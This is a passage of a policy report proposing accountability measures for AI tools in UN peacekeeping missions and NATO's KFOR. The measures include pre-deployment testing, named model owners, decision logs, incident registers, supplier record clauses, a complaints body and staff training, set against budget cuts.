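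Repairing a mission's records would probably cost more than the analyst's time. UN auditors found that several missions had incomplete or late data, and a mission would have to fix these problems before it could trust the test results. One way to pay is to reserve a tenth of every technology project's budget for testing. For the 2024–2025 rollout of Unite Aware, that would have been about $88,000.

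A named owner would keep testing the model after approval and could change its threshold or switch it off. An inquiry could then ask why the owner had not changed the threshold or switched the model off. If the owner leaves, the mission should stop using the model until someone takes over.

Challenges Forum wants missions, host governments and the Security Council to share accountability more evenly for carrying out a mandate. This is fair when a government blocks patrols and then blames the UN for failing to protect people. But it would be a poor rule for software, because too many people already share responsibility for it.

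The peace operations department could introduce both requirements by extending its procedure on AI-generated pictures and sound to software that analyses data. It already plans to review that procedure by June 2027. In its 2025 background paper, Challenges Forum also asked which guardrails must be in place by 2027. The head of the department can sign such a procedure without a vote by member states. Morocco may still object, because it wants the Special Committee to make such policy.

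NATO already has principles and self-assessments, so it mainly needs to apply them to a particular operation. Defence and Security reports that Loutas, a NATO official, wants to apply its toolkit to major use cases and adapt it based on the results. A vehicle-flagging program in Kosovo would be a good case, because soldiers could compare the flags with what they find in the cars.

### Logs, incident reports and suppliers' records

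A mission's software can be audited only if someone keeps records. In the earlier example of 200 villages over 50 weeks, the log would have 10,000 rows, which fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. At one minute per alarm, the duty officer would need less than ten hours over the whole period to explain her responses to all 575. The mission would also have to save every version of the model.

A shared incident register would let missions learn from one another's mistakes. Suppose a translation tool confuses "passed" with "attacked" about once a year in each of five missions. Staff in each mission would see one odd mistake, but a register would reveal a pattern. Airlines and air forces have long collected reports of near misses, usually without punishing crews for honest errors. A register for peace operations should include false alarms that staff caught and attacks the software missed, as well as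 cases in which someone was hurt.

NATO's secrecy makes it harder for the two organisations to share one register. Even a harmless-looking entry can help people evade checks. If KFOR published that its classifier misreads snow-covered number plates, smugglers would leave the snow on theirs. NATO could share such entries with the UN and contributing states in confidence and publish only yearly totals by type of error. The totals would not satisfy the driver of a wrongly flagged car, but they would give journalists and parliaments some figures to ask about.

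Many of the records an inquiry needs belong to suppliers. Challenges Forum expects procurement to matter more for trust in missions as AI tools become more consequential. The UN's standard contract already requires suppliers to cooperate with investigations. A special clause for AI could list the records they must keep, such as test results, known faults and every change to the model, and require them to hand these over within a few days of an incident. The clause should also let a claims board see the records in confidence.

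A large software company may refuse the clause, or charge more to accept it, because the UN is a small customer. The UN would have a stronger bargaining position if its organisations bought together or made the clause a condition of bidding. It could also run models on its own servers and save the versions itself, but it would need staff who can do this.

### Somewhere to complain

The Institute for Security Studies (2025) recommends that the African Union and Africa's regional economic communities set up independent panels to review AI in digital peace operations. The panels would include young people and experts on human rights and data science. They could check whether a warning model misses more attacks in one province than another. But a resident whose own record is wrong also needs someone to review her case.

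A right to complain is not enough to ensure a remedy. UNMIK's advisory panel recommended compensation for the families in Kosovo's contaminated camps, but the UN did not pay it.

The ombudsperson for the UN's sanctions list of suspected Islamic State and al-Qaida members may be a better model. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless every state on the sanctions committee agrees to keep the name or the matter goes to the Security Council. A complaints body for missions could have a similar power over data. If it found that a record or a village's rating was wrong, the mission would have 30 days to correct it or explain in writing why it refused. Liaison assistants could take complaints orally, and the body could examine a file without revealing the mission's informants.

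The Secretary-General could probably create such a body by administrative decision, but member states would have to approve the budget. A staff of five at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, or about 0.02 per cent of the peacekeeping budget. Compensation above the 1998 limits would require a new General Assembly resolution.

NATO's 32 members would have to agree to a reform that covered all of KFOR. One contributing country could act sooner by letting Kosovo's residents complain to its own military ombudsman or data protection authority.

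### Training, and what UNIDIR's centre could add

Challenges Forum calls for investment in the skills of UN staff and of the countries that send troops and police, including data and AI literacy, computer security, coding and legal awareness. Its *Effective Use of New Technologies* also recommends making operations data-driven "to a much higher degree". If missions become data-driven faster than their personnel gain these skills, more officers will depend on forecasts they cannot judge.

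Officers from some contributing countries may have used decision-support software for years, while others have not. Four of the ten largest contributors of UN troops and police are African, and participants in Accra said that many leading AI models perform poorly in African settings. Yet an officer from a neighbouring country may notice a mistranslated proverb that a better-equipped colleague would miss.

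A mission needs to train only the officers who read its alerts. If there are 40 of them and half leave every six months, giving each newcomer half a day of practice would take 20 working days a year, plus the trainer's time. Newcomers could practise on the mission's own past forecasts, which a course in their home countries could not provide.

The UN's staff college already offers webinars on AI and conflict prevention. According to Digital Watch's *Peacebuilding and AI in focus at UNSSC webinar series*, a common message was that AI should support human judgement, not replace it. Such training is useful for civilian staff at headquarters, but an operations officer also needs to practise rejecting a bad alert while patrols wait.

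The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) could help provide the expertise that missions lack. Its *A new home for AI governance* (2026) announced UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June. UNIDIR describes the centre as a permanent platform in Geneva for research, dialogue and capacity-building. A permanent centre can keep working between summits, when governments tend to lose interest.

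Pakistan, one of the largest contributors to UN missions, and Switzerland organised a briefing before the launch (UNIDIR, 2026). Pakistan's involvement may help the centre reach the armies that supply peacekeepers as well as the diplomats who negotiate about military AI.

The centre could write a standard test for warning models, train instructors from contributing countries and analyse entries in an incident register. But it has no authority over missions, and it would need extra money and staff for this work. It should not hear complaints about tools it helped to test. UNIDIR is drafting voluntary guidelines for industry, which could supply wording for contracts.

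### Less money and a new Secretary-General

In July the General Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, 10 per cent less than the year before, and states do not pay all they approve. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) cites an estimate that members owe about $3.5 billion for peacekeeping, of which the United States owes more than $2.3 billion. When Guterres proposed a smaller regular budget for 2027, the UN warned that efficiency gains alone would not end the cash shortage, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

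This makes even cheap safeguards difficult, because testing a model and giving it a named owner takes staff, and the UN is cutting posts. The shortage may also speed up AI adoption. Challenges Forum expects that officials may ask the UN's innovation teams to expand digital tools faster to save money. A mission that has lost a quarter of its soldiers may be tempted to fill the gap with a model, but it has also lost some of the people who would have noticed the model's mistakes. A mission that cannot afford to test a tool should use its experienced staff and a map instead.

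Politics makes the money harder to find. In *UN peacekeeping in crisis*, Adebajo (2026) blames the Trump administration for preventing the UN from carrying out its peacekeeping duties and sees few, if any, ways for the organisation to fight back.

Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and the Institute for Security Studies expects his successor to make new proposals. The institute reports analysts' concern that the 2026 review has no mechanism for implementation and follow-up. It considers divisions among states a much larger threat, because governments say they support peace operations but do little about particular crises such as Sudan. The institute also reports criticism that the review avoids accountability.

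A departmental procedure is less vulnerable to these changes than a recommendation in the review because it stays in force until someone revokes it, and staff have to follow it even if the Secretary-General never mentions AI. A new leader could also use the change to ask every mission, in the first months of 2027, for a list of its AI tools and their owners, before anyone has to defend past decisions.

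### Would strict rules leave peacekeepers worse equipped?

UN peacekeepers are often "outgunned", as Global Issues put it in September. Armed groups can buy a drone and attach a grenade without an impact assessment or a procurement committee's approval. Critics of heavy regulation fear that paperwork will delay peacekeepers' preparations for such attacks.

cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* raises a related concern about military competition. It argues that Western reforms based on meaningful human control are strategically defensible only under certain conditions, and calls for commitments that other countries can verify. No such commitment is likely from a militia in Ituri.

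The objection is strongest for base defence, where a delay of seconds can kill people. There, commanders should test and approve a system, including any automatic functions, in advance and review each use afterwards. The objection is much weaker for a forecast of next week's attacks. In the earlier example, patrols reached fewer attacks because a more sensitive model produced more false alarms. A test would have prevented that loss of effectiveness.

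Rules can still be too burdensome. If the head of mission had to approve every update to a translation program, patrols would work with an old version or use their own phones. The amount of checking should depend on the harm an error could do and whether someone is likely to notice it. A program that translates a meeting could need only a short test and an owner, whereas one that ranks villages should go through all four steps.

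### What could start without a new agreement

States would take a long time to agree on general rules for military AI. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* points out that they still dispute what meaningful human control requires in practice. Many of the reforms above are closer to the behavioural steps that *Navigating the AI frontier* describes as most feasible.

| Reform | Gap it would help to close | Who could start it | New agreement among states? |
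|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports in mandates | The Council does not know which tools missions use | Security Council | Yes |
| AI terms with host states | Nobody has settled what a mission may analyse or share | Secretariat and host government | Yes, with the host state |
| Declaration of contingents' AI | Commanders do not know what software units bring | Secretariat or force commander | Only to make it binding |
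| Test before use | Nobody knows how often a tool is wrong | UN peace operations department; NATO commands | No |
| Named owner | No individual had a duty to prevent the harm | Head of mission; NATO commander | No |
| Logs | An inquiry cannot reconstruct a decision | Head of mission; NATO commander | No |
| Incident register | Missions repeat one another's mistakes | UN Secretariat | Only to share it with NATO |
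| Access to suppliers' records | Trade secrets block an inquiry | UN and NATO buyers | No |
| Complaints body | Residents cannot correct errors or obtain a remedy | Secretary-General; individual KFOR contributors | For its budget and higher compensation |
| Training | Users cannot judge an output | Missions and contributing states | No |

Missions should probably start with the owner and the log. The owner can order the other checks, and without a log, neither a complaints body nor a supplier's records would show what the officer saw. The head of mission could start both with an instruction. The reforms that would help residents most depend more on governments, which would have to pay for a complaints body and accept higher compensation when many are already behind on their dues.
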